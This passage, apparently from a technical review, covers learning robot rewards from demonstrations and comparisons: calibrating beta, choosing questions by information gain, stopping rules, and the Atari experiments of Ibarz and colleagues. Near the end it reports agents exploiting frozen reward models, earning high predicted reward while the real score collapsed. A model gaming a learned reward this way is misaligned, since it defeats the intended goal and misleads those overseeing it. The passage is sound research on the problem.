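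In a later simulation, Bıyık and colleagues tested using one demonstration before the comparisons, adding it afterwards, and ignoring it. They ran 100 trials on each of four tasks, with up to 15 comparisons. Ignoring the demonstration gave significantly lower alignment, especially early on, and starting with it was slightly but consistently better than adding it afterwards. The demonstration was the best motion, by the simulated person's standards, in a set of 500,000 ready-made comparisons. Both experiments therefore measure the value of a good demonstration, which is probably an upper limit on the value of one that a person struggled to produce.

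### Setting beta

Palan and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for choices, with little tuning. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 for demonstrations and a choice model without a β, which is equivalent to a β of 1. In both papers, a difference in reward counts 50 times as much in a choice as in a demonstration. In the experiment on order, where they knew the demonstration was free of human error, Bıyık and colleagues raised its β to 0.2.

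A designer shouldn't copy β = 0.02 without checking the scale of the features. Suppose a robot records the clumsy motion as 50 time steps, each with features (4, 6), and adds them up. The total is (200, 300), so β = 0.02 now has the same effect as β = 1 did before. With the original features, β = 0.02 barely moved the prior, but with the summed features it would give B 79.6%.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β by calibration. They give the person a known reward function, ask for feedback that follows it, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable:

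β̂ = the β that maximises Σᵢ [β r(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β r(c′))]

Here r is the known reward, cᵢ is what the person did on attempt i, and the inner sum covers everything she could have done. If the options are the same each time, the best β makes the expected reward under the Boltzmann rule equal the average reward she got.

In the example, suppose the designer asks her to follow weights A. In five attempts, she produces the direct motion twice, the detour twice and the clumsy motion once. Her average reward is 8.37, slightly better than the 7.89 expected from picking at random, so β is about 0.14. With that β and the full sum, the learner gives B a probability of about 58% after one clumsy demonstration. If all five attempts were clumsy, her average would be 5.52, which is worse than random. The best nonnegative β would then be zero, so the learner would ignore her demonstrations.

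Five attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.24 here. Ghosal and colleagues used four reward functions with five pieces of feedback each. In simulations where the person followed the Boltzmann rule, their estimates for demonstrations were off by only 0.054 on average. A whole path through a grid contains many separate decisions, so it provides more information about β than one attempt does in this example.

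They also simulated people whose errors weren't random, including some who were short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moment of a motion. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses because it learned the wrong reward. For those with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β set to 1. Calibration reduced it to 0.11, close to the 0.05 of a learner that knew both biases exactly.

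Calibration didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about where their actions would lead, which is the bias in the study closest to misunderstanding the controls. When this bias was strong, no combination of β and reward function fitted the behaviour well, and the best β varied more from one reward function to another. A designer can check for similar variation by calibrating β on several tasks. If the estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, a single β describes that person poorly. Similar estimates don't guarantee that the learner will recover the right reward, because in some of the simulations it failed even though β was stable.

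Calibration also assumes that people can adopt a reward function on request. This is easy when the task is to follow a marked path past a box, but harder for a reward such as "mostly closeness, with some regard for clearance", which a person may interpret differently from the designer. The learner would then attribute the effects of that misunderstanding to clumsiness.

### Learning beta and the weights together

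A designer who can't calibrate β can learn it along with w. Bıyık and colleagues derive a version of this for the noise in people's choices, and Ghosal and colleagues suggest it for feedback in general. For demonstrations, the normalising sum is essential. Without it, any motion with a positive reward looks more probable as β rises, so the learner would tend to choose the largest β allowed, even after a clumsy demonstration.

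Suppose the learner in the example uses the full sum and starts by treating 0.02 and 1 as equally likely values of β for demonstrations. After three clumsy demonstrations, the probability that β = 0.02 is 99%, because the motion is poor under both A and B. The probability of B rises to only 53.7%. One answer in favour of the direct motion then raises the probability of A to 98.8%, compared with 11.7% when the designer fixed β at 1.

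This works much less well if the distorted motion looks skilful. If the keyboard had turned the direct motion into the detour all three times, the learner would assign a probability of 95.5% to weights B and 91% to β being 1, because the detour is exactly what a competent person with weights B would show. One answer would then raise the probability of A to only 82%. Joint learning can detect clumsiness when the motion is bad under every set of weights it considers, but a wide swing around a box may look sensible under the wrong weights.

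### Which way to err

When there is no good estimate of β, Ghosal and colleagues recommend setting it too low rather than too high, and they prove three results that support this. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, so a low value only makes the learner less certain. As β rises, the learner becomes more confident. If the person picks a worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially with β. In the example, the probability of the clumsy motion under A is at most exp(−4.64β), which is below 1% at β = 1.

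The example also shows that a low β gives up some useful information from a good demonstration, but comparisons can quickly replace it. If she produces the direct motion perfectly and the learner interprets it at β = 0.02 without the sum, A's probability is only 52.7%. One comparison then raises it to 99.1%.

In the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, setting β too high led to much worse behaviour, while setting it too low had little effect on regret but increased the error in the estimated weights. A designer who only wants the robot to behave well can probably ignore this error, but one who wants to use the weights to explain a person's preferences should be more careful. Erring towards a low β is also less safe when learning from comparisons. In one test, simulated people were much better at comparing than at demonstrating, and a β that was too low for comparisons made the learner choose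 poor questions.

Extra demonstrations also make the prior more confident, even when they repeat the same error. Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration was the reliable choice across their tasks, and Bıyık and colleagues leave open how many are best.

A designer who already has several recordings from the same keyboard can give them the combined weight of a single demonstration. This means dividing β by n in the published update, or raising each demonstration's probability to the power 1/n in the full update. Three clumsy demonstrations would then leave B at 89.9% instead of 99.9%. This is sensible when the recordings share the same distortion, but it wastes information when their errors are mostly random. The DemPref papers don't test this approach.

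The first few answers can reveal an overconfident prior if the designer records the probability that the learner assigns to each answer before asking the question. In the example, the prior from three demonstrations with the full sum gives her choice of the direct motion a probability of 1.1%, while the prior at β = 0.02 gives it 45%. One surprising answer could be a slip, but after two or three, I would lower β for the demonstrations and recalculate the posterior from the same data, without having her repeat any answers.

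Ghosal and colleagues criticise the habit of always starting with demonstrations and then refining with comparisons. They found that demonstrations provide more information when people choose well, but comparisons provide more when people choose badly, even if β is the same for both. When a person with a low β gives a demonstration, she chooses almost at random from all possible motions, many of which provide little information about what she wants. A comparison can limit her to two motions that differ in a useful way.

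This seems to contradict the proof by Bıyık and colleagues that demonstrations should come first, but that proof assumes that the designer will use demonstrations at some point and that the learner's model of the person is correct. Under those conditions, starting with demonstrations helps the learner choose better questions. Ghosal and colleagues instead ask which kind of feedback to collect next. A designer who already has recordings can start with them at a low β and lose little. If calibration puts β close to zero before anyone has recorded the task, it may be better to go straight to comparisons. The analysis by Ghosal and colleagues doesn't include the time or effort each kind of feedback takes, so a quick demonstration may still be worth recording even when it provides less information than a comparison.

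## Choosing the comparisons that correct the prior

After the demonstrations, DemPref refines its estimate of the weights by asking the person to compare motions. Each question goes through the same loop:

1. The learner draws a set of weight vectors from its current distribution, which starts as the prior from the demonstrations.
2. It searches for a pair of motions whose comparison should reveal a lot about the weights.
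3. The robot shows both motions, and the person picks one.
4. The learner multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability that the Boltzmann rule gives to her answer.
5. It stops if no further question is worth its cost, and otherwise returns to step 1.

The learner plans only one question ahead. A better plan would account for every answer she might give and the best follow-up to each, but Bıyık notes that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so it quickly becomes impractical. The loop's performance therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing each question.

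### Volume removal

Palan and colleagues used a rule called volume removal. For each possible answer q to a question Q, let P̄(q) be the average probability of that answer over the sampled weight vectors. If she gives answer q, the multiplication in step 4 leaves a share P̄(q) of the total probability and removes the rest. The expected amount removed is

V(Q) = Σ P̄(q) [1 − P̄(q)] = 1 − Σ P̄(q)²

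V is highest when the learner considers all the answers equally likely. With K options, the averages P̄(q) add up to 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and V can't exceed 1 − 1/K. Now suppose that all K options are the same motion. Every weight vector gives each option a probability of 1/K, so V reaches its maximum. Bıyık and colleagues used this argument to prove that a question with identical options is optimal under volume removal, even though no answer to it can change the learner's beliefs. (Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities instead of squaring the averages, but the bound and the conclusion are the same.)

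The table applies the rule to the three motions from the previous section. It assumes that weights A and B are equally likely and that β is 1 for choices. The last column shows the expected information in her answer.

| Question | Volume removal | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or detour | 0.496 | 0.71 bits |
| Direct or clumsy | 0.496 | 0.71 bits |
| Detour or clumsy | 0.143 | 0 bits |
| Detour or the same detour | 0.500 | 0 bits |

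Volume removal gives a slightly higher score to comparing two copies of the detour than to either of the useful questions. It correctly gives a low score to comparing the detour with the clumsy motion, because a person with weights A and a person with weights B would pick the detour with the same high probability.

In practice, the search for motions is difficult and usually finds only a locally optimal question. Bıyık writes that volume removal works "thanks to" these local optima. It may also work because of an approximate choice probability that Palan and colleagues give, min(1, exp(w · [Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)])). When the two motions are identical, this formula gives each a probability of 1, so the question removes nothing and becomes the worst one available. If their software used the approximation to choose questions, it would have avoided such pairs.

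### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the learner's:

IG(Q) = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With M sampled weight vectors, the learner can estimate the difference as

IG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σ P(q | w) log₂[P(q | w) / P̄(q)], summing over the samples w and the answers q

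H(answer) is high when the learner can't predict her answer, and volume removal also selects questions this way. The subtracted term is high when she would struggle to decide even though she knows what she wants. With two copies of the detour, both terms are 1 bit, so her answer would give the learner no information. For the direct motion against the detour, the learner's uncertainty is 0.99 bits and hers averages 0.28, so the expected information gain is 0.71 bits. The calculation takes about as much computing as volume removal.

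This favours easy questions without needing a separate rule for easiness. However, the learner estimates the person's uncertainty with the Boltzmann rule, so it can only avoid difficulties that the rule describes. If two motions differ in several ways at once, the rule may predict a confident answer where a real person has to think hard about the trade-off.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: driving, throwing an object into baskets, the Fetch reaching task and a simple mathematical system. They ran each task 100 times with randomly generated reward functions, choosing questions from a fixed pool of 500,000 to speed up the search. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. It also did better on the three tasks they repeated with a continuous search. The simulated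 people followed the choice rule that the learner assumed, which favours both methods, but information gain relies on that rule more.

Studies with real people support the claim that information-gain questions are easier to answer. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and throwing tasks, and twelve answered questions about motions on a physical Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). For driving and throwing, these questions also included significantly fewer pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, people preferred the motion the robot had learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left Fetch out of this test because optimising a motion for the arm took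 too long.

Bıyık and colleagues don't mention using demonstrations in these tests, so the tests show which questions work better but not how well either method corrects a bad prior. The earlier study that compared DemPref with IRL chose its questions by volume removal, so the participant who found them "tricky" may have been reacting to that method rather than to comparisons in general.

### Keeping the demonstration as an option

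A poor demonstration can also be one of the options in a question. In iterated correction, Palan and colleagues show the person her own demonstration beside two new motions, and she ranks all three. Her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. If she gave several demonstrations, the robot stores them all, picks one at random for each question and replaces that one with her favourite. Each question therefore has at least one option that reflects what she wants to some degree, even if the search produces two poor motions.

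The researchers tested this on the simulated driving and spacecraft-landing tasks. For each task, they generated 100 demonstrations and used the ones with the lowest and highest alignment scores as starting points. The table shows how many questions DemPref needed without iterated correction to match the alignment it reached after ten questions with iterated correction.

| Starting demonstration | Driving | Landing |
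|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 | far more than 25 | about 20 |
| Best of 100 | about 20 | about 15 |

Iterated correction helped more when the starting demonstration was bad. With the best demonstration, its advantage on the landing task was not statistically significant. Palan and colleagues explain that a bad demonstration can be improved in many ways, while anything better than an excellent one probably looks similar to it. Because volume removal searches for varied motions, it seldom finds an improvement on an excellent demonstration.

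This is encouraging for demonstrations spoiled by an interface, but all 100 demonstrations came from an optimiser, so none had the detours typical of keyboard control. Some of the advantage may also come from showing a third motion, since the ordinary method, as described in the paper, shows only two. The study with real people didn't use iterated correction.

The demonstration stays in the prior even after it is replaced as an option. If she ranks her own demonstration last every time, the learner still counts it as evidence of what she wants, and her rankings have to outweigh it. Repeated rejections, like other surprising answers, are a reason to lower β for that demonstration.

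### Answers that say more than "this one"

A ranking contains more information than a single choice. Palan and colleagues model it as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best motion, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(ranking | w) = Πᵢ exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξⱼ)), summing over every ξⱼ from place i downwards

Here ξᵢ is the motion in place i. In simulation, ranking three motions worked as well as choosing the best of five. This makes sense because three motions have six possible orders, which can provide up to 2.6 bits, while a choice among five can provide at most 2.3. The places after first don't always add useful information. If someone ranks the direct motion first, the detour second and the clumsy motion third, the order of the last two gives no evidence about whether she has weights A or B. The simulation also didn't measure the effort of ranking, which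 grows as the motions become more alike.

People sometimes have no preference, and forcing them to choose turns this into noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested an "about equal" answer. They assume that a person can't reliably notice a difference in reward much smaller than δ:

P(ξ₁) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁))]

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(ξ₁) P(ξ₂)

With δ set to 1, a person who sees two equally good motions answers "about equal" 46% of the time. In simulation, offering this option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both methods. Part of the improvement came from the information in these answers, because ignoring them slowed learning on three of the four tasks. The option still helped when δ varied between simulated people and the learner had to estimate it. The studies with real people didn't offer this option.

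The option also stops volume removal from favouring pairs of identical motions, but only for some values of δ. At δ = 1, the three answers to such a pair have probabilities of 27%, 27% and 46%, so the question no longer gets the maximum score. At δ = 0.69, each answer has a probability of one third, and the useless question is optimal again. The information gain from this question is zero at every δ.

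Bıyık adds a slider that lets people show how strongly they prefer one motion over another. He proves that if people place the slider without error, the worst-case error in the learned weights is never larger than with ordinary comparisons of the same motions. This result applies to real people only if they use the slider consistently, which the proof assumes.

### When to stop asking

Every question takes up some of the person's time. If c(Q) is the cost of a question, measured in bits, Bıyık and colleagues stop when

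max over Q of [IG(Q) − c(Q)] < 0

The cost can also reflect how hard a question is to interpret. In one experiment, a question had a lower cost if its two motions differed much more in one feature than in any other, such as two paths with different clearance but nearly the same height. The designer still has to decide, without a formula, how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

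They prove that this rule is optimal. The expected information from a list of questions can't exceed the sum of what each question would provide if the robot asked it now, so if even the best single question isn't worth asking, no list is either.

The proof holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of two features a person cares about, or whether she wants more or less of it. A question about either feature is worth 0.5 bits, because there is an even chance she doesn't care about that feature and answers at random. A third question identifies which feature matters with 89% reliability, and is also worth 0.5 bits. If every question costs 0.55 bits, the robot stops under the rule. But if it asks the third question and then asks about the feature her answer points to, it can expect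 to gain 1.39 bits at a cost of 1.10.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain is not adaptive submodular. If it were, a question would never become more valuable, on average, as answers came in, and this example would be impossible. The rule's near-optimal results in simulation suggest that such cases may be rare. Looking two questions ahead before stopping is still safer, at least when the learner has asked only a few questions.

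### Whether demonstrations should come first

The theorem that demonstrations should come first compares two schedules. In one, the learner builds the prior and then chooses questions. In the other, it chooses the questions without the demonstrations and adds those afterwards. Under either schedule, the total information is

I(w; demonstrations) + I(w; answers | demonstrations)

I is the expected information about w. The demonstrations contribute the same amount of information under both schedules, so only the information from the answers can differ. Bıyık and colleagues argue that questions chosen using the demonstrations must be at least as informative as questions chosen without them.

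The inequality holds for a single question because the learner picks the most informative one given the demonstrations. The proof then applies it to a whole sequence of questions, but picking the best question at each step doesn't always produce the best sequence.

For example, suppose that four sets of weights, W1 to W4, are equally likely, and that the person answers these questions without error:

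- X separates W1 and W2 from W3 and W4.
- Y separates W1 and W3 from W2 and W4.
- Z separates W1 from the other three.

Without a demonstration, the learner can ask X and then Y, which always identifies the right weights. Suppose she first gives a demonstration that raises the probability of W1 to 50% and leaves the others at 17% each. Z becomes the best single question, because it yields 1 bit of information, compared with 0.92 for X or Y. If her answer rules out W1, three sets of weights remain, and one more question may not be enough to separate them.

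If she gives this demonstration with probability 75% under W1 and 25% under each of the others, and otherwise gives a different one, the demonstration followed by two questions provides 1.875 bits on average. Asking the two questions first provides the full 2 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't hold for every sequence, even when the model of the person is right. The loss here is small, so starting with demonstrations may still be a good rule of thumb.

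A wrong model of the person is a more serious problem when demonstrations are spoiled. The theorem uses the learner's own measure of information, so a clumsy motion that makes the learner confident in the wrong weights counts as informative. The supporting simulation avoided this problem by using the best available trajectory as its demonstration, so it did not test the order with a poor one. It used only one demonstration because more would have made the small difference between the schedules even smaller.

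Using the demonstration before or after the comparison questions changes only which questions the learner asks. The same questions and answers give the same final posterior in either order, because the learner multiplies the same probabilities. Asking first therefore keeps a bad demonstration from influencing the questions, but the demonstration still has its full effect on the estimated reward weights once the learner adds it. A designer who doubts a recording could use a uniform prior to choose the first few questions, then check how well the demonstration would have predicted the answers before deciding how much to rely on it.

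### When questions fail to undo a bad prior

The learner estimates the value of a question from its current beliefs, so when it is confident in a wrong belief, it can assign almost no value to a useful question. If A and B are equally likely, asking the person to compare the direct motion with the detour is worth 0.71 bits. If demonstrations have raised the probability of B to 98.3%, the same question is worth 0.08 bits, and at 99.9% it is worth only 0.005 bits. With almost any realistic penalty per question, the stopping rule would then end the session before the person could correct the error.

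Sampling can make this worse. At 99.9%, 100 independently sampled weight vectors have about a 90% chance of including no A. The samples then all predict the same answer to any question, so the estimated information is zero for every question.

A simple protection is to mix the prior with a small share of the original uniform distribution. If the learner gives 90% weight to the prior from three clumsy demonstrations and 10% to an even split between A and B, the question is expected to provide 0.21 bits of information. One answer in favour of the direct motion then raises the probability of A to 83%, compared with 12% without the mixture. The DemPref papers don't test this, and the right share for the uniform distribution would depend on how often demonstrations mislead.

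Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, loosen the prior only where the teaching was poor. Their method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, discards what they showed about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the questions with the most information gain are about them.

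In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, after ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The researchers judged each learner by the true reward of the 20 motions it rated highest. Averaged over 20 versions of the tasks, their method scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions. A learner that kept the misleading prior but chose questions about the neglected features learned more slowly than their method, so choosing better questions doesn't make up for a bad prior.

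Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer questions about the coffee task. Both the corrected prior and a short explanation of which feature to watch significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when used with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although some people disliked having to focus on one feature. In an earlier study, another 12 people had given new demonstrations by hand instead. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than demonstrating (3.8 against 31.7 on the workload scale), but overall workload did not differ significantly.

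In the study with real people, the researchers told the learner which features the teaching had neglected. Outside the study, a robot has to work this out itself. If it wrongly marks a well-taught feature as neglected, it throws away good information and performs worse until new answers replace what it lost.

An awkward interface could cause the opposite mistake. Merker and colleagues detect neglected features from statistical variation in the teaching data, and they simulated neglect as people ignoring a feature. But a keyboard that pushes every motion wide produces a consistent clearance, which would probably look like careful teaching. For these errors, a designer could use the marked-path test instead of statistical variation and loosen the prior on the features the keyboard distorts.

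The motions being compared can also be too similar. Suppose the learner needs to find out whether a person wants more clearance or less, with a weight of 1 or −1, and β is 1. If the robot offers two slightly altered versions of her demonstration that differ by 0.2 in clearance, her answer gives only 0.007 bits of information. If they differ by 2, it gives 0.47 bits. Small variations on a wide swing can therefore leave the error almost unchanged, however many of them she compares.

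*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with motions based on the learner's current best estimate. In simulations, a method that generated options this way, with some random exploration, stopped producing informative questions after about eight, and the correlation between the learned and true rewards levelled off at about 0.6.

CRED instead samples many weight vectors and keeps a varied subset. It finds the best motion for each, then has the person compare the pair of motions with the highest information gain. It also searches for a scene that makes the answer more informative, for example by moving objects on a table. A person can't reveal how she feels about the robot passing over a laptop if no sensible path in the scene goes near one. In simulation, CRED reached correlations between 0.91 and 0.998. Without the varied weights or without the scene changes, it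 learned more slowly or ended with a worse result.

Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task with each of three methods. On the tabletop task, the median correlation was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random motions in random scenes, and 0.51 with motions based on the best estimate. The difference between CRED and random motions was significant on a delivery task but not on the tabletop task. People also found CRED's questions easier.

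Tung and colleagues started from a uniform prior and told people which preferences to express, so they did not test recovery from a bad demonstration. CRED draws its varied weights from the learner's current beliefs. If a bad prior has already ruled out the right weights, the samples will differ from each other but all be wrong. A designer who starts from spoiled demonstrations should therefore broaden the prior first.

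Another problem is that some informative motions are unsafe to show on a physical robot, so Merker and colleagues used simulated motions. They cite research that found reward models trained only on acceptable motions give too much reward to behaviour people reject. The comparison videos should therefore include some clearly bad motions, even if the real arm never performs them.

Comparisons can't recover a preference that the features can't express. Suppose the features are closeness and clearance, but the person also wants the arm to move slowly. If she picks the slower of two motions and it also passes further from the box, her answer raises the estimated weight on clearance. If the motions differ only in speed, every weight vector predicts an even chance of either answer. The question then has zero information gain, so the learner will never select it.

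The designer has to add such questions deliberately. Suppose a person compares six pairs of motions with equal features and picks the slower motion every time. Someone with no preference about speed would pick the slower motion in all six pairs, or the faster one in all six, only about 3% of the time, so the designer should add speed to the features and recalculate the posterior from the answers already collected.

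A neural network can learn a reward without a list of features, but its many parameters make it difficult to sample different versions of the reward, and a robot needs those samples to choose questions by information gain. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that makes this sampling practical for neural networks.

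## Combining demonstrations and comparisons in deep reinforcement learning

DemPref can learn from about fifteen comparisons because it has only a few weights to estimate. A neural network that learns a reward from images has many thousands of parameters, and none of them stands for clearance or height. The designer can't write a prior over them that means "she probably wants the gripper low", or set how far to trust a demonstration with a single β. Instead, demonstrations can shape the starting policy, supply some of the experience the agent learns from, add a term to its training loss, or provide examples for the reward model (the network that predicts reward). A bad demonstration is easier to correct for in some of these uses than in others.

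Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues that learned from comparisons alone. They did so because an agent that explores at random seldom reaches interesting situations, so the person has little worth comparing, and because comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour.

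### How the Atari agents learned

Training went through these steps:

1. An expert played several episodes of a game, and the agent learned to imitate them.
2. The agent played the game. Software cut random clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) from its play, and an annotator picked the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trained on these answers. The agent then trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model.
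4. The agent played another 100,000 steps and learned from the model's rewards. The annotator judged new pairs and the reward model trained on them. This step ran 500 times, for 50 million steps in total.

The reward model gives each observation o on the screen a reward r̂(o). Its score for a clip σ is the sum over the clip, R̂(σ) = Σ r̂(o). The Boltzmann rule turns the scores of two clips into P(σ₁) and P(σ₂), the predicted probabilities that the annotator picks each one. The rule needs no separate β here, because the network can make its rewards larger or smaller to match how consistent the answers are. Training minimises

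loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁) + μ₂ log P(σ₂)], summing over the labelled pairs

μ₁ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first clip, 0 if she preferred the second and 0.5 if she found them equally good, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. She could also answer that she couldn't compare the clips, and the software then discarded the pair. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that she answered at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. A single wrong label can then change the odds between two reward functions by at most 19 to 1.

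The software chose clips at random. The researchers had also tried choosing the pairs of clips for which the reward model's predictions were most uncertain, but this worked no better and slowed training. In most experiments the annotator was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the researchers could run many of them and check the learned reward against the true one.

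### Which demonstrations later comparisons can override

| Route | What the demonstration does | Can later comparisons override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Sets how the agent first behaves | Yes, if the agent tries something better and the annotator sees it |
| Replay buffer | Supplies experience to learn from | Yes, because the reward model scores it again |
| Training loss | Keeps raising the value of the demonstrated actions | Only if the gain is large or the designer phases the term out |
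| Reward model | Wins every automatic comparison | Yes, with enough answers on the same point |

The starting policy continues to matter during training because the annotator compares clips of the agent's own play. If a robot has learned to always swing wide around a box, the annotator never sees a tighter path and can't prefer it. The Atari agents took random actions 10% of the time at first and soon only 1%, and such occasional actions are unlikely to add up to a whole new path.

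The replay buffer stores past steps, which the agent samples as it learns. New experience replaces old experience, but the demonstrations stay permanently and the agent samples them more often. This is fairly harmless even when the demonstrations are flawed, because the software calculates the reward for each sampled step with the latest reward model. Once that model has learned from comparisons to give a wide swing a low reward, a demonstration containing one becomes a useful example of a bad motion.

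The training loss is much harder to override. The agent estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest value. For each demonstrated action a_E, its loss includes the term

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 1 for any other. The term is zero only if the demonstrated action's value is at least 1 higher than every other. It stays in the loss throughout training, whatever the annotator says.

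A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a tight path is worth d more than the demonstrated wide path under the learned reward. Let the loss be half the squared error in each path's estimated value, plus the margin term with weight λ. While the margin is unmet, the loss is lowest when the estimate is λ too high for the wide path and λ too low for the tight one. The agent therefore picks the tight path only if d is greater than 2λ.

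Ibarz and colleagues set λ to 1 and rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. With their discount of 0.99 per step, the reward on the tight path would need to be one standard deviation higher for about 51 steps in a row for the discounted difference to reach 2. The real threshold will differ because their agents also learned from states that no demonstration visited, where the margin term has no direct effect.

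The reward model learned from demonstrations through automatic labels. For each pair of clips that the annotator judged in step 2, the software also compared each clip with a random demonstration clip and labelled the demonstration as better. With 500 answers from the annotator, this added 1,000 automatic labels, two-thirds of the data at that point. After 6,800 answers, they made up 13%. Later answers can outweigh the automatic labels, but only if they concern the same behaviour, and few random clips may show the gripper passing the box.

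With spoiled robot demonstrations, automatic labels could lead the reward model to reward jerk. In the Maniformer experiments, policies that copied demonstrations kept most of the detours but lost much of the jerk. If a demonstration and the robot's imitation both go wide, comparing them provides little evidence about clearance. But the demonstration is jerkier, and it's automatically labeled as better. Ibarz and colleagues worked only with games, so they didn't test this.

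### What the demonstrations added, and where they hurt

Ibarz and colleagues tested agents on nine Atari games with 1,133 to 6,800 labels, usually running each setup three times. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven games. Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to give a significant improvement.

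The researchers report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. They assumed 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels would take about nine hours. The demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game, at 15 steps a second. The saving is large, but the estimate relies mostly on converting simulated answers into hours.

Collecting this much data would take much longer on a robot arm. At 45 seconds per comparison, as in the Fetch study, 6,800 comparisons would take 85 hours. Running 50 million steps at 15 per second would take 39 days without a break. That many steps is practical in a game, which can run faster than real time, but not on a physical arm.

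In Enduro, a racing game, demonstrations made the agents worse. The expert averaged 641 points. Agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations scored about 1,600, while agents that also had demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200. The comparisons let the agents score well above the expert but didn't remove the expert's influence. More labels raised the score only when there were no demonstrations.

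When the researchers gradually phased out the margin term, Enduro scores rose, which suggests that the term caused much of the harm. But scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrations were good. No single schedule suits both cases, so a designer who doesn't know how good the demonstrations are can't tell which schedule to use. The term's weight has to reflect how much the designer trusts the demonstrations, as β does in DemPref.

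A weak demonstrator isn't always a problem. In Pong, the expert lost by 8 points on average, but agents trained on those games with automatic labels won by about 19, as did agents trained without demonstrations. Agents needed very few simulated labels to learn Pong in any setup, so they may have learned too quickly for the demonstrations to matter.

Automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is difficult and the demonstrations were strong. They hurt in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. The best strategy is to tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it, but the expert never did this. Many automatic labels must have been little better than guesses, because a random clip of mediocre play is not reliably better than a clip of the agent's play. Breakout scores varied widely between runs, so it is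 uncertain how much the labels hurt.

A learned reward can also fail after training has gone well. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that earned few points in the game but scored highly under the model, so the predicted reward rose as the real score collapsed. They found lasting exploitation only with frozen models. If labelling continues, the annotator sees such behaviour and marks it as bad, and these labels can correct the reward model. A robot that learns a reward from one session of comparisons and then optimises it is using a frozen reward, so the comparisons should resume once the robot has found a motion that scores highly.

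Real annotators did about as well as the simulated one in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game they also punished deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. These answers count as errors here because the researchers had told the annotators to judge only the outcome, but if the goal is to learn what a person wants, a difference from the game score isn't necessarily an error.

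An expert game tester gave all the demonstrations, so the weak ones in Enduro, Breakout and Pong show the effect of poor play. They don't show what happens when someone knows the right motion but can't produce it through a hard interface. Comparisons may work differently in the two cases, since a person who struggles with the controls can still recognise a good motion.

In these experiments, the researchers hid the score on the screen, but accidentally did so slightly differently in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play. This difference reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. Kinesthetic teaching of robots creates a far larger difference because a person's hands appear in the camera view, so this kind of method would need images without them.

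### Learning from ranked or worsened demonstrations

If some demonstrations are better than others, a person can rank them instead of treating them all as good. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a reward model on ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise the predicted reward. The reward model is meant to capture what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, so that the policy can continue that improvement beyond the best one. In two simulated locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the resulting policies were significantly better than any of the demonstrations.

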